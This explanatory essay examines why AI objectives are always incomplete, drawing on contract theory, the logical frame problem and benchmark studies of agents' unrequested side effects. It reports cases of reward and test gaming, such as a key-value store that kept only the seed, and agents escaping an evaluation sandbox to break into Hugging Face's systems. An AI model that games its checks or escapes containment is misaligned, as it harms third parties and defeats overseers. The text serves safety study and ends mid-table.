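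The number of combinations of variable settings grows quickly as variables are added. Thirty yes-or-no variables have 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A person who judged one every second without stopping would need about 34 years. With ten more variables, it would take about 35,000 years. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) says complete contracts are routinely impossible partly because the number of possible states is enormous "for all but trivial domains". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the point to large language models, whose real uses are too complex for anyone to generate all the possibilities.

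There are too many cases for designers to judge each one, but they may not need to. If each variable adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the others, thirty weights are enough to score all 1.07 billion settings. If each pair of variables can also interact, the designers need 435 more numbers, which is still manageable. The difficulty comes from exceptions that follow no short rule, as when the patients' injuries reverse a verdict and their religion reverses it again. How much information an objective needs is a separate question, and researchers have derived mathematical bounds on it.

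### Variables that did not exist before

Suppose the owner gives the coffee robot a web browser and a payment card so that it can order beans. The robot can now change her bank balance, sign her up for subscriptions and put her address in a shop's database. A list of variables that covered everything in the kitchen is now incomplete, although nothing in the kitchen has changed.

People can also develop new wishes. Krentsel and colleagues note that people often discover what they want only by seeing a system run. A company might realise that it wants a human to approve large refunds only after its agent has processed the first four-figure one. Before that refund, the company had no such requirement and perhaps no such preference.

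Variables that don't exist yet come closest to making the list impossible to complete, because no amount of work beforehand can uncover them. But a designer can use general terms. "Spend no money without asking" covers payment methods that nobody has invented. The obstacle therefore applies to lists that name particular variables. However, a general rule broad enough to cover everything new will also forbid things the owner would have welcomed, so someone has to work out the exceptions.

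### Closed and open domains

Designers can list every variable in a board game. The rules of chess fix the pieces, the legal moves and the possible results, and no move creates a new kind of piece. This makes chess a closed domain, even though it has far more than a billion positions, too many for anyone to list. Its objective fits in one line because the players care only about the result.

Krentsel and colleagues use an even smaller example, a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 255. Its output must equal (*x* + *y*) mod 256, and there are 65,536 possible inputs. Both gaps can be certified closed, but only for this property. If people also care about the circuit's speed, power consumption or heat tolerance, each needs its own requirement and a larger model of the environment.

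Whether a domain is closed depends on what people care about and what the system can affect. A chess program that can decide how long to occupy a shared computer affects other people's work, which the rules of chess don't cover. A closed domain doesn't guarantee a good objective, either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to spin in circles around targets that earned points, and it never finished the race. The designers could have included finishing the race in the objective, but they hadn't expected that a system could score well without finishing.

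An agent with a computer and internet access can affect other people's files, accounts and servers, and can write new programs that affect still more. Designers can try to limit what the agent can affect by isolating it, but this works only if the isolation holds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation exploited an unknown flaw in the proxy that supplied software packages to their sandbox. They reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Krentsel and colleagues classify this as a failure of both kinds, because the evaluators had assumed the environment was isolated and the task rewarded finding solutions without requiring the agents to find them inside that environment.

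### How people manage with incomplete contracts

Even if contracts are always incomplete, they can work because courts and customs supply implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a person who is paid only for each box she carries and finds a vase in her path. She walks around it, although her written contract doesn't mention vases. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or her reputation, or simply feel guilty.

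Courts generally aim to fill a gap in a contract as the parties would have filled it. In one of Shavell's examples, a builder and a buyer have no clause about a steep rise in the price of materials. If they would have agreed to release the builder in that case, they want a court to release him too, and because they can expect it to, they can safely leave the clause out. But a court cannot fill a gap that concerns something it cannot verify, such as how hard a photographer worked.

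Ownership can also settle what a contract leaves open. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many potential impurities for the contract to specify purity in advance. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. If the power plant had bought the mine, it could order coal with less ash. Hart uses the term "residual control right" for the right to decide what the contract omits.

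Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is the capacity to put a decision into practice. The owner of a coffee robot has formal authority over the vase, but she may lack real authority because the robot can get through the narrow gap before she looks up.

Unlike the person carrying boxes, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's robot cannot predict which actions the community would condemn, and its objective does not penalize those actions. The first problem is smaller than it was in 2018, because a modern language model can usually predict that people will mind a broken vase. Krentsel and colleagues grant that agents have broad knowledge from training, but warn that developers cannot rely on them to apply every unstated requirement, particularly those known only to people inside an organization.

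Prediction also isn't enough by itself. A robot that maximizes −*t* may predict exactly how angry its owner will be, but the direct route still gets the higher score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to treat predicted condemnation as a loss. They consider writing a community's norms into the objective as impossible as writing a complete contract.

### When is a clause worth writing?

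Leaving events out of a contract can make economic sense. Shavell estimates that a couple and their photographer might need 15 minutes to agree on what happens if he has a car accident on the way to the wedding. If an accident is very unlikely, they are better off without the clause. Let *p* be the probability of the event, *l* the loss if it happens and no clause covers it, and *c* the cost of including the clause. The parties will tend to leave the clause out if *pl* is less than *c*. This rule covers only events they have already thought of, so they can't use it to decide how long to spend looking for others.

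On this view most omissions are harmless and some are sensible. An AI designer could reason the same way. Suppose a requirement would cost $100 to write and test, and leaving it out could cause a $10,000 loss. The requirement is worth adding only if the chance of that loss is above 1%. If an ordinary program has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing it, the expected loss is ten cents, and the designer should leave the requirement out.

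The calculation treats *p* as fixed. That is reasonable for car accidents, which don't become more common because a contract leaves them out, but less so for ash in coal, since the mine's owner can save money by supplying coal with more of it. Tirole similarly allows for a seller who finds a cheaper way to satisfy the letter of a contract and delivers something worse.

An optimizer can make a loss much more likely. Suppose an agent tries *N* programs and keeps the one with the highest score. Each program has an independent chance *p* of 1 in 100,000 of exploiting the missing requirement, and any program that does so outscores every program that doesn't. The agent will therefore keep an exploiting program if it tries even one, so the probability of a loss is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

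| Programs tried | Chance of a loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | $0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1% | $100 |
| 100,000 | 63% | $6,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | $10,000 |

The $100 requirement is worth its cost after about a thousand attempts. The table understates the danger in one respect, because it assumes that the agent searches blindly. Krentsel and colleagues point out that every error message and benchmark score gives a coding agent more information about what its tests reward.

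Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The benchmark generated its test values predictably from a starting number, called a seed. The agent's program kept only the seed and recomputed each value when asked, instead of storing it. It ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to state that the program must store what its users give it. A human programmer would hardly ever have delivered such a program by accident, so by Shavell's rule that requirement would not have been worth writing.

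Their requirement gap comes from ambiguous, conflicting and outdated requirements as well as missing ones. They offer their cases as illustrations, which show that agents do find omissions but not how often. Other evidence is needed to estimate how often agents cause unlisted side effects.

The economic rule still works for omitted variables that the agent gains nothing by changing. A designer could therefore concentrate on variables whose change would raise the score, such as those that draw on the same limited resources as the rewarded ones. But identifying them requires predicting the agent's strategies, and people often use an optimizer because it finds strategies they would have missed.

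Valuing requirements one at a time also fails. Suppose a program has two omissions that offer the agent nearly the same gain and would cause the same loss. Fixing only the first prevents no loss, because the agent exploits the second. Fixing both prevents the whole loss. The value of a requirement is the loss it prevents minus the loss from whatever the agent does instead, and a designer who doesn't know the next-best exploit cannot calculate it.

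The other two quantities in the rule also change. An automated pipeline can copy a faulty program to many services before anyone notices, which increases *l*. Krentsel and colleagues also expect *c* to rise as agents learn to find the common omissions themselves, because the remaining ones will be rarer and harder to discover. Their example is a storage agent that deletes files correctly but has no instruction on whether they should stay deleted after someone restores a backup.

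AI reviewers that work from the same incomplete requirements can miss the same omission, although adding more of them is easy and does catch ordinary bugs. If neither the requirements nor the reviewers' instructions include storing arbitrary values, a hundred reviewers could all approve the faster key-value store.

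## How is this related to the frame problem?

AI researchers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when they wanted programs to reason about actions. A program that uses logic to predict the result of an action needs a description of what the action leaves unchanged. The frame problem is how to provide this without listing every unchanged fact. Several papers on side effects link the frame problem to the difficulty of writing an objective. A close link would be encouraging for designers, because logicians have largely solved the original problem.

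### Writing down what stays the same

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* recounts their example of a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it. McCarthy and Hayes began with axioms, sentences that the program takes as given, for what each action requires and brings about. These weren't enough to prove that the conversation would take place, because they didn't rule out the caller's telephone vanishing while he looked up the number. McCarthy and Hayes had to add an assumption that he still had it.

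A frame axiom is a statement that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the need for such axioms with an object that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. If a program has only the rules that painting changes colour and moving changes position, it can't conclude that the object in the garden is blue, because the rules leave open whether moving changes colour too.

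Suppose the coffee robot has 10 actions and its designers describe the kitchen with 100 facts, which makes 1,000 action-fact pairs. If each action changes two facts, the designers need 20 axioms for the changes and 980 frame axioms for everything that stays the same. In general, *M* actions and *N* facts require almost *MN* frame axioms. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* notes that this burdens both the person who must think of the axioms and the program that must reason with them.

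The designers seem to have to go through the robot's actions one by one, because almost any fact can change under some action. A blanket axiom such as "if anything is blue, it stays blue" would be shorter, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett points out in *Cognitive Wheels* that it is false as soon as the robot can paint things red.

### Indirect effects and missing preconditions

The ramification problem is one of two companion problems that also make the axioms about change hard to write. An action can have many interdependent effects, and stating them all is a huge task. *On Action Theory Change* (2014) traces the problem to work by Finger in 1987. If a spoon is resting in a cup, moving the cup moves the spoon. If a designer writes only that the cup moves and everything else stays put, the axioms wrongly imply that the spoon stays where it was. Many side effects are ramifications in this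 sense, such as the vase falling over when the coffee robot moves towards the sofa.

The qualification problem is that nobody can list everything that has to be true for an action to work. Dennett quotes McCarthy's illustration, an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the missionaries get eaten. McCarthy imagines a solver who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When McCarthy excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter. When McCarthy gives the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

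The leak and the missing oars violate unstated preconditions of the puzzle, whereas the bridge is a way of reaching the goal that the puzzle's author never considered. An optimizer searches for such options, as the cauldron agent did when it got around its 50-kilogram limit by building other agents.

All three problems also turn up outside formal logic. *ProRAC* (2025) tested language models on reasoning about actions and related their errors to the frame, ramification and qualification problems. For example, the models sometimes overlooked indirect effects or ignored stated preconditions. The best performer was DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, so newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

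### How logicians shortened the list

The designers would like to replace the 980 frame axioms with a single default rule that a fact stays as it was unless there is evidence that the action changes it. Logicians call this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic can't express it, because adding a premise in classical logic never removes a conclusion. If a program has proved that a red block is still red after a move, learning that the block landed in a pot of blue paint doesn't invalidate the proof. Researchers therefore developed nonmonotonic logics, in which adding a premise can remove an earlier conclusion.

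McCarthy's version, circumscription, treats every change as an abnormality and considers only histories in which no abnormality could be removed without adding another. Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, objected that researchers had mostly not tested whether such logics gave the expected answers on practical problems. Their test case, now known as the Yale shooting problem, showed that circumscription could fail on a very simple story.

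Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, and firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him. In the history people expect, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the only change after the loading is Fred's death. In another history, the only change is that the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, so Fred survives. No axiom explains the unloading, but circumscription still allows this history because the unloading is an abnormality that replaces the abnormality of Fred's death. The program therefore can't conclude that Fred dies. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) calls McCarthy's 1986 way of applying circumscription incorrect and credits Baker with a successful modification in 1989.

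Raymond Reiter's successor-state axioms avoid this trade between changes by organizing the axioms around facts. Each fact gets one axiom of this form:

A fact is true after an action if and only if either the action makes it true, or it was already true and the action doesn't make it false.

For example, the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it, or it was already loaded and the action was neither firing nor unloading it. Waiting does neither, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. The coffee robot's designers now need about 100 axioms, one per fact, instead of 1,000.

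Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational frame problem, which successor-state axioms solve, from the inferential one, which is that even a short description can take a long time to use. A program with 100 facts and a ten-step plan may still have to carry each fact forward through each step, making 1,000 small inferences even if hardly anything changes. Thielscher's fluent calculus addresses this by describing how an action updates the state as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved".

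Reiter's "if and only if" is correct, however, only if the designers have listed every action that can change the fact. If dropping the gun also unloads it and nobody wrote that down, the program will prove that a loaded gun is still loaded after being dropped. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* explicitly assumes that someone has written all the axioms about effects, and seeks a procedure that generates the frame axioms from them. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* suggests that the ultimate limit may be the lack of a uniform way to decide which agents can affect which facts. Logicians no longer have to list what an action leaves unchanged, but only because they assume a complete list of what it changes, which nobody has for an open-ended agent.

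### Dennett's robots

Philosophers adopted the term for the wider problem of how an agent can find the relevant consequences of an action among all the others. Dennett introduces this problem with a story about three robots.

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it doesn't work out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Next they build R2D1, which labels each consequence relevant or irrelevant. The bomb goes off while R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore.

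More knowledge wouldn't have saved R1D1. Dennett supposes that it knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect, including 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon and 0.999996 that there are no live elephants in the room. It would still have to find the probability about the bomb among all the others before time ran out.

Relevance also depends on the task. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, while the newly exposed shelf matters if it is cleaning. A designer could write rules for which facts matter in which context, but the robot would then need to recognize the context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress of ever broader contexts. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, argued that we cannot limit in advance what could turn out to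 be relevant.

One reply is that people overlook consequences all the time, so a robot that misses some is no worse than they are. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain which consequences the robot should consider and which it can ignore.

The wider frame problem is easiest to manage in simple or narrow settings, where an objective is also easier to write. Dennett mentions an early robot, SHAKEY, whose surroundings were so simple that it could get by with going through all the frame axioms. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* similarly predicts that, without a principled way to avoid unnecessary changes, people will be able to deploy advanced AI only in narrow domains where a designer can list everything the agent should not do.

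### Predicting a change and minding it

R1 failed at prediction. Its objective was to keep itself going, and it would never have chosen to pull out a bomb if it had foreseen the result. A fourth robot that foresaw everything could still push the bomb through a hatch into the next room, where somebody stores paintings, and wheel out its battery. It would know that the paintings would be lost, but would go ahead because its objective doesn't mention them. The objective problem therefore remains even for a robot that has no frame problem.

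Conversely, R1 would still pull out the bomb even if its designers gave it a perfect objective that covers the paintings and everything else anyone cares about. Solving one problem therefore doesn't solve the other, and they differ in several more ways.

| | Frame problem | Objective problem |
|---|---|---|
| What the list covers | Facts that an action leaves unchanged | Changes that people would mind |
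| What makes an entry correct | How the world behaves | What people want |
| What leaving something out means | Under the default rule, the fact stays the same | Changing the variable costs nothing |
| Entries for 10 actions and 100 facts | Up to 1,000, or about 100 with Reiter's axioms | 100, if the variables don't interact |
| What a mistake looks like | The world differs from the prediction | The score is high |

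The technical problems are very different, as a count of entries shows. An objective scores outcomes, so it needs one weight for a broken vase, however many ways the robot has of breaking it, and avoids the multiplication of actions by facts that troubled McCarthy and Hayes. A designer with 100 known variables starts with a list about as short as the one Reiter ended with. The objective is hard to write because of the 101st variable, which isn't in anyone's vocabulary yet. In Tirole's terms, the designer mainly faces search costs, whereas logicians reduced the ink costs of describing the world.

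The defaults also differ. A logician's default, the law of inertia, keeps an unlisted fact as it was, whereas an objective allows any change to an unlisted variable. Designers can reverse this with an impact penalty, which discourages changes even to variables nobody named, and so works like a default rule about values. But the law of inertia describes what happens and an impact penalty expresses what people want to happen, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. For example, a dirty floor will probably stay dirty while the robot makes coffee, but that is no reason to discourage the robot from cleaning it.

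An agent can also discover mistakes in its predictions more easily than omissions from its objective. Dennett wants a robot making a midnight snack to be "surprised" when it finds that someone has glued the beer glass to the shelf. The surprise is evidence that the robot's model of the world is wrong, and a robot that learns can use it. The coffee robot gets no such evidence about the vase, because it expected to deliver the coffee in ten seconds and did. Someone who cares about the vase has to tell it that something went wrong.

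### Do most things stay the same?

The law of inertia rests on the observation that most things don't change when somebody acts. Fodor objected that some actions change a great deal. Painting a chair leaves nearly everything else in the room as it was, but setting off a bomb doesn't. He also argued that whether most things stay the same depends on which properties one counts. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so turning off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe.

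Logicians can deal with fridgeons by leaving them out of the vocabulary. A designer who wants to protect whatever the objective doesn't name has less freedom, because the vocabulary has to include the things people care about, and the designer doesn't have a complete list of those. Very detailed descriptions don't help either. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that many real environments are chaotic, so even a typical action such as moving around can eventually change the weather. People usually don't mind that, but they would mind a hurricane, and counting changes doesn't distinguish the two.

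Even with a sensible vocabulary, "most actions leave most things alone" describes actions in general, and an optimizer doesn't choose actions at random. Harmful plans can be rare and still be the ones it picks, as with the agent that tried many programs and kept the highest-scoring one. Years of watching ordinary robots would therefore give a misleading estimate of what an optimizer will do.

Reiter's axioms are less exposed to this problem. They apply to each action separately, so they predict the results of unusual actions correctly too, provided that the designers have listed all the effects. A missing effect matters more when a planner chooses between plans by their predicted results. R1's plan looked good because R1 predicted that the bomb would stay in the room. A planner that compares thousands of plans in this way will tend to favour those whose harmful effects its model misses, just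 as it favours those whose harmful effects its objective omits.

### Identity, shared cause or analogy?

Researchers have linked side effects to the frame problem with different degrees of confidence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) mentions in a footnote that avoiding side effects intuitively seems related to the frame problem. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* draws an analogy, in which a reward specifies what to do but may omit the "frame properties", meaning what not to do. Lindner and colleagues split a reward into one part for the task and another for how to behave in the environment regardless of the task, and call the second part "related to" the frame problem.

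*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) makes the strongest statement, that side effect avoidance "poses a version of the 'frame problem'", because each action can have many effects and explicitly penalizing all the bad ones is impractical. That reason fits the ramification problem better. Frame axioms state what an action doesn't change, and they were a nuisance because there were so many obvious ones. Bad effects, by contrast, are often far from obvious, which is why designers miss them.

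The two problems are analogous rather than identical, but both require long lists for the same reason. People describe actions and tasks by what changes and take the rest for granted. Dennett remarks that people don't notice utterly banal facts when they plan, such as that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* explains incomplete rewards similarly. People easily forget to mention that they want their vases whole because the vases already are. Designers have to supply these facts and wishes if a program starts with no knowledge of the world or a robot starts with no preferences.

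*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) uses the term for something less closely related to the original problem. Its "extended frame problem" is that any fixed encoding of values will misfit situations that the AI system itself creates. For example, designers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly, and the system learns to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. Spizzirri argues that the concept of transparency has then split in two, and that the encoding can't separate the two meanings because the distinction didn't exist when the designers wrote it. That is hard to accept, since people gave convincing but false accounts of their own reasons long before there were AI systems. The designers could have drawn the distinction, so this is a variable they overlooked. Spizzirri's broader point, that a system can create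 situations its designers never considered, is the problem discussed earlier of variables that don't yet exist when the objective is written. It doesn't depend on anything McCarthy and Hayes described.

The objective problem is closest to the wider, philosophical frame problem, because an objective can serve as a test of relevance. R1D1 could have skipped the colour of the walls if it had considered only consequences that affected its score. Symbolic AI programs have long used a similar shortcut, which Drew McDermott named the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates only the facts that there is reason to think have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a robot that fetches a cup without checking for a spoon in it, since its goal doesn't involve a spoon.

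Checking only the variables that affect the objective saves time, but it makes an omitted variable harder to notice. A coffee robot that checks only what affects delivery time never computes what happens to the vase. If its owner asks for a list of expected consequences before it sets off, the list won't include the vase.

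## How common are side effects that nobody thought to list?

A side effect is a change an agent causes that is not part of its task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, lists negative side effects first among its five problems. One of its examples is a robot that knocks over a vase because its objective covers only one aspect of a large environment. The agenda gives no measured rates of side effects, since few learning agents worked outside games and laboratories at the time.

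Language-model agents now send email, edit company records and run commands on people's computers, and researchers have started to count the side effects. Reported rates range from under 1% of runs to more than half, probably in large part because the studies used very different tasks.

### Collected surprises

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about machine-learning systems that surprised the people who built them. Researchers told 16 first-hand for the collection, and the rest come from interviews and publications. The collection concentrates on behaviour that researchers came across while working on something else, and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will manipulate or coerce someone. This makes it better evidence about accidents than a set of demonstrations would be.

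Some of the accidents came from gaps in the objective. In a StarCraft II experiment, researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some units' shields regenerate, so instead of killing those units, the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again.

Other accidents came from gaps in the environment. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the play area at first had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the area. Later the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get into the hiders' forts, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the boundary walls. The researchers hadn't seen either of these tricks when they made the first fix, which dealt only with running away.

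The omitted variable can even lie outside the apparatus. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal, and deliberately left out capacitors. The search found a circuit that scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio receiver. It amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which were steady enough to pass a test lasting two thousandths of a second.

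These cases show that experts in several branches of machine learning fail to notice omissions in their objectives. Dharna and colleagues conclude that developers should distrust a new objective even after extensive testing. But they chose the cases for being surprising, and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing surprising happened, so the 26 cases could come from a few hundred runs or many millions.

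The collection doesn't measure severity either. The accidents described here happened in simulators and a laboratory, and they mostly spoiled the experiment rather than harming anyone outside it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was much more serious, but we can't estimate a rate from a single incident either.

### Counting unrequested changes

To calculate how often side effects occur, researchers also have to record the runs without any. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized, and a program counted every other change the agent made as a violation. The researchers therefore didn't have to foresee each possible mistake. The method works because the three tools form a closed domain, in which the program can detect every change.

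Eleven language models each attempted every task, for a total of 2,211 runs. They achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2%. Even among the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. The models had fairly similar success rates, but their rates of unauthorized changes ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%.

Many of the violations came from ambiguous requests. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice has sent two with that subject. The agent's instructions were to ask in such cases, but the models acted without asking in 38.8% of these runs. On the unambiguous tasks, 8.4% of all runs and 4.1% of successful runs included a violation.

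Links between items also seem to affect the violation rate. It was 9.4% when the item to be changed stood alone, 22.1% when the item belonged to something like a recurring meeting or an email thread, and 21.0% when related records were in another tool. For example, an agent that answered a customer's email might also comment on the linked internal ticket. *Task Success Is Not Enough* treats this as an association, since the groups of tasks may differ in other ways.

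Every task contained a deliberate trap, so the 15.2% isn't a rate for ordinary office work. The figure also depends on a strict definition of authorization, and it falls to 7.6% if only changes visible outside the user's workspace count. It treats a stray comment on a ticket the same as a confidential email sent to the wrong customer, so it doesn't measure harm.

Most of these violations look like mistakes. Forwarding the wrong email doesn't help an agent complete its task, whereas breaking the vase does help the coffee robot. More than a third of failed runs included an unauthorized change, compared with about an eighth of successful ones, which also suggests mistakes. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate older software, also checks what failed runs leave behind, because experts in healthcare and administration had warned its designers about lasting changes to files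 and records. If most side effects are mistakes, better models may cause fewer of them, but that would not show that those models are safe under strong optimization.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found much lower rates. On business tasks that required no changes, an agent with a command line tried to make a change in 9 of 465 runs (1.9%), and an agent limited to a fixed set of tools did so in 2 of 466 (0.4%). These tasks weren't adversarial, and it is probably easier to avoid unwanted changes when the task requires no changes. The researchers counted the requests that the agents sent and didn't check the final state of the business software.

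The highest rate comes from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding agents. The researchers had one model make small, innocent-looking changes to the wording of ordinary tasks, with up to five attempts per task, until another agent completed the task and also caused damage. This produced 1,046 altered tasks, and the researchers kept the 150 that scored best for quality. In one, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can safely run twice. The agent avoids appending the contents again by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change.

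Across the models tested, 58.2% of runs completed the task and caused the damage. Every task was included because some agent had already caused that damage, so the figure measures how often other agents repeat a known accident. The repetition is still informative because all the tested models were stronger than those Chen and colleagues used to find the accidents. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) explains such accidents by treating the user's instruction as an imperfect proxy for the user's intent.

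### What automatic checkers miss

Benchmarks often score agents with a verifier, a program that checks whether the task succeeded. Some developers also use the verdict as a reward in training, so any change the verifier doesn't check is left out of an objective actually used to train agents. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) looked for such gaps in two benchmarks. In AppWorld, agents use simulated everyday apps to do things like request payments or queue songs. In WorkArena, they fill in forms and order items on a business platform.

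A complete verifier would check that the requested change happened and that nothing else changed. Programmers call the second requirement the frame condition, and specifying it is another instance of the frame problem.

Abrich tested both requirements by editing a correct run by hand so that it left out some work, entered a wrong value, or added a change nobody had requested. For the added changes, a separate check of the stored data tested whether the change had taken effect. The verifier then graded the edited run.

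The verifiers rejected 252 of the 261 runs with missing or wrong work. The other nine were harmless, because the field that Abrich left blank already had the right value by default. Added changes got through more often:

- In AppWorld, Abrich repeated the last action of a correct run, such as sending a payment request. The repeat added new data in 15 runs, and the verifier passed six of them.
- In WorkArena, Abrich filled in a form field that the task didn't mention. The verifier passed all 36 of these runs when it checked once, after the form had gone in.
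- In a further test, the WorkArena verifier checked after every entry. It caught 16 of 24 runs with an extra field and passed the other eight.

These fractions don't estimate what share of unrequested changes the verifiers miss in normal use, because Abrich read the verifiers' code before designing the edits and looked where gaps were likely. The runs also weren't independent. Tasks from the same template nearly always got the same verdict, so "six of 15" amounts to two templates out of five. The 36 WorkArena runs covered only 12 fields on two kinds of form, and technical problems prevented another 48 planned comparisons.

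Agents sometimes repeat a payment request even when nobody has planted the error. Among 249 published runs in which older agents created a payment request, 29 repeated the call, and six of these left two identical requests in the database. All 29 runs failed the tests.

One of the two faulty AppWorld templates is in the benchmark's training set. Three published training methods that use this set would give a run with a duplicate payment request the same full reward as a correct run. Training would therefore neither encourage nor discourage the duplicate, just as the Boltzmann optimizer favored neither state of the hall lamp. Abrich trained no agents, so it is unknown whether training would lead agents to exploit such gaps.

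Abrich repaired the AppWorld tests by adding a count. For example, the music queue had to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all the correct runs. They also passed an earlier run in which an agent had queued the right songs and then started playing music, which nobody had asked for. The repair had added the count to the list of variables checked, but the list still omitted whether music was playing.

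Language models that review a record of the run also miss side effects. Abrich cites a test called AgentHorizon, in which the best reviewer for this category identified the mistake in only 24.1% of 232 runs with bad side effects. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that people write a grading checklist before the run, when they often can't anticipate side effects such as an unrequested item in a shopping cart. The paper recommends a separate review of the whole run to look for such changes, which can improve the grading but happens too late to prevent them.

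### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A record of past side effects can be used to estimate what share of future ones will be of a new kind. The Good-Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of side effects recorded. Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 side effects, and 25 kinds appear only once. The estimate is then that 25/1,000, or about 2.5%, of future side effects will be of a kind the company has never seen.

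This works because we can pick one of the 1,000 records at random and treat it as if it came last. It would have been new to the company only if none of the other 999 was of the same kind, which is true of 25 of the 1,000 records.

Side effects have a long tail if many kinds are each rare but together make up a notable share of the total. The tail can account for a larger share of the harm than of the number of side effects. If each of the 975 familiar side effects costs the company $10 and each of the 25 rare ones costs $10,000, the rare ones account for about 96% of the loss. The Good-Turing estimate would still be 2.5%, because it covers only how often new kinds appear.

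The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts its records. If "email to the wrong person" is one kind, it may appear hundreds of times. If each combination of sender, recipient and attachment is its own kind, nearly every kind appears only once and the estimate approaches 100%. The records also omit side effects that nobody noticed, such as duplicates that pass every test.

Even with sensible categories, the rule assumes that future side effects come from the same distribution as past ones, and repairs change that distribution. If the company prevents every kind of side effect on its record and nothing else changes, the number of side effects falls by about 97.5%, but all the remaining ones are of kinds it hasn't recorded before.

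An optimizer can change the distribution much more, because it selects for any side effect that raises its score, however rare. The first 1,000 records don't show which unseen kinds would raise the score, and the 2.5% figure no longer applies.

### How a few bad plans become a likely choice

Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019), in *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, calculated how much a search can increase the chance of a bad choice. They consider a company whose AI looks for the strategy with the highest return, for instance when setting insurance prices. With some strategies, regulators may fine the company or customers may boycott it when they find out, and the AI doesn't count this cost. The paper calls these strategies unethical.

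If an ethical and an unethical strategy have the same true return, the unethical one's apparent return is higher by the amount of the cost the AI doesn't count. This cost varies between strategies, so the apparent returns of unethical strategies are also more spread out. The same reasoning applies to any plan that damages an omitted variable, as long as such plans tend to score higher.

Let η be the share of strategies that are unethical and *p* the chance that the AI chooses one. Beale and colleagues measure the effect of the search with an odds ratio:

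Υ = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] ÷ [η/(1 − η)]

A ratio of 1 means the AI is no more likely to choose an unethical strategy than someone picking at random. In the simulations, the AI chose the best of 10,000 strategies, 10% of which were unethical. The table shows the chance that the chosen strategy was unethical.

| Advantage of unethical strategies | Normal returns | Returns with fatter tails |
|---|---|---|
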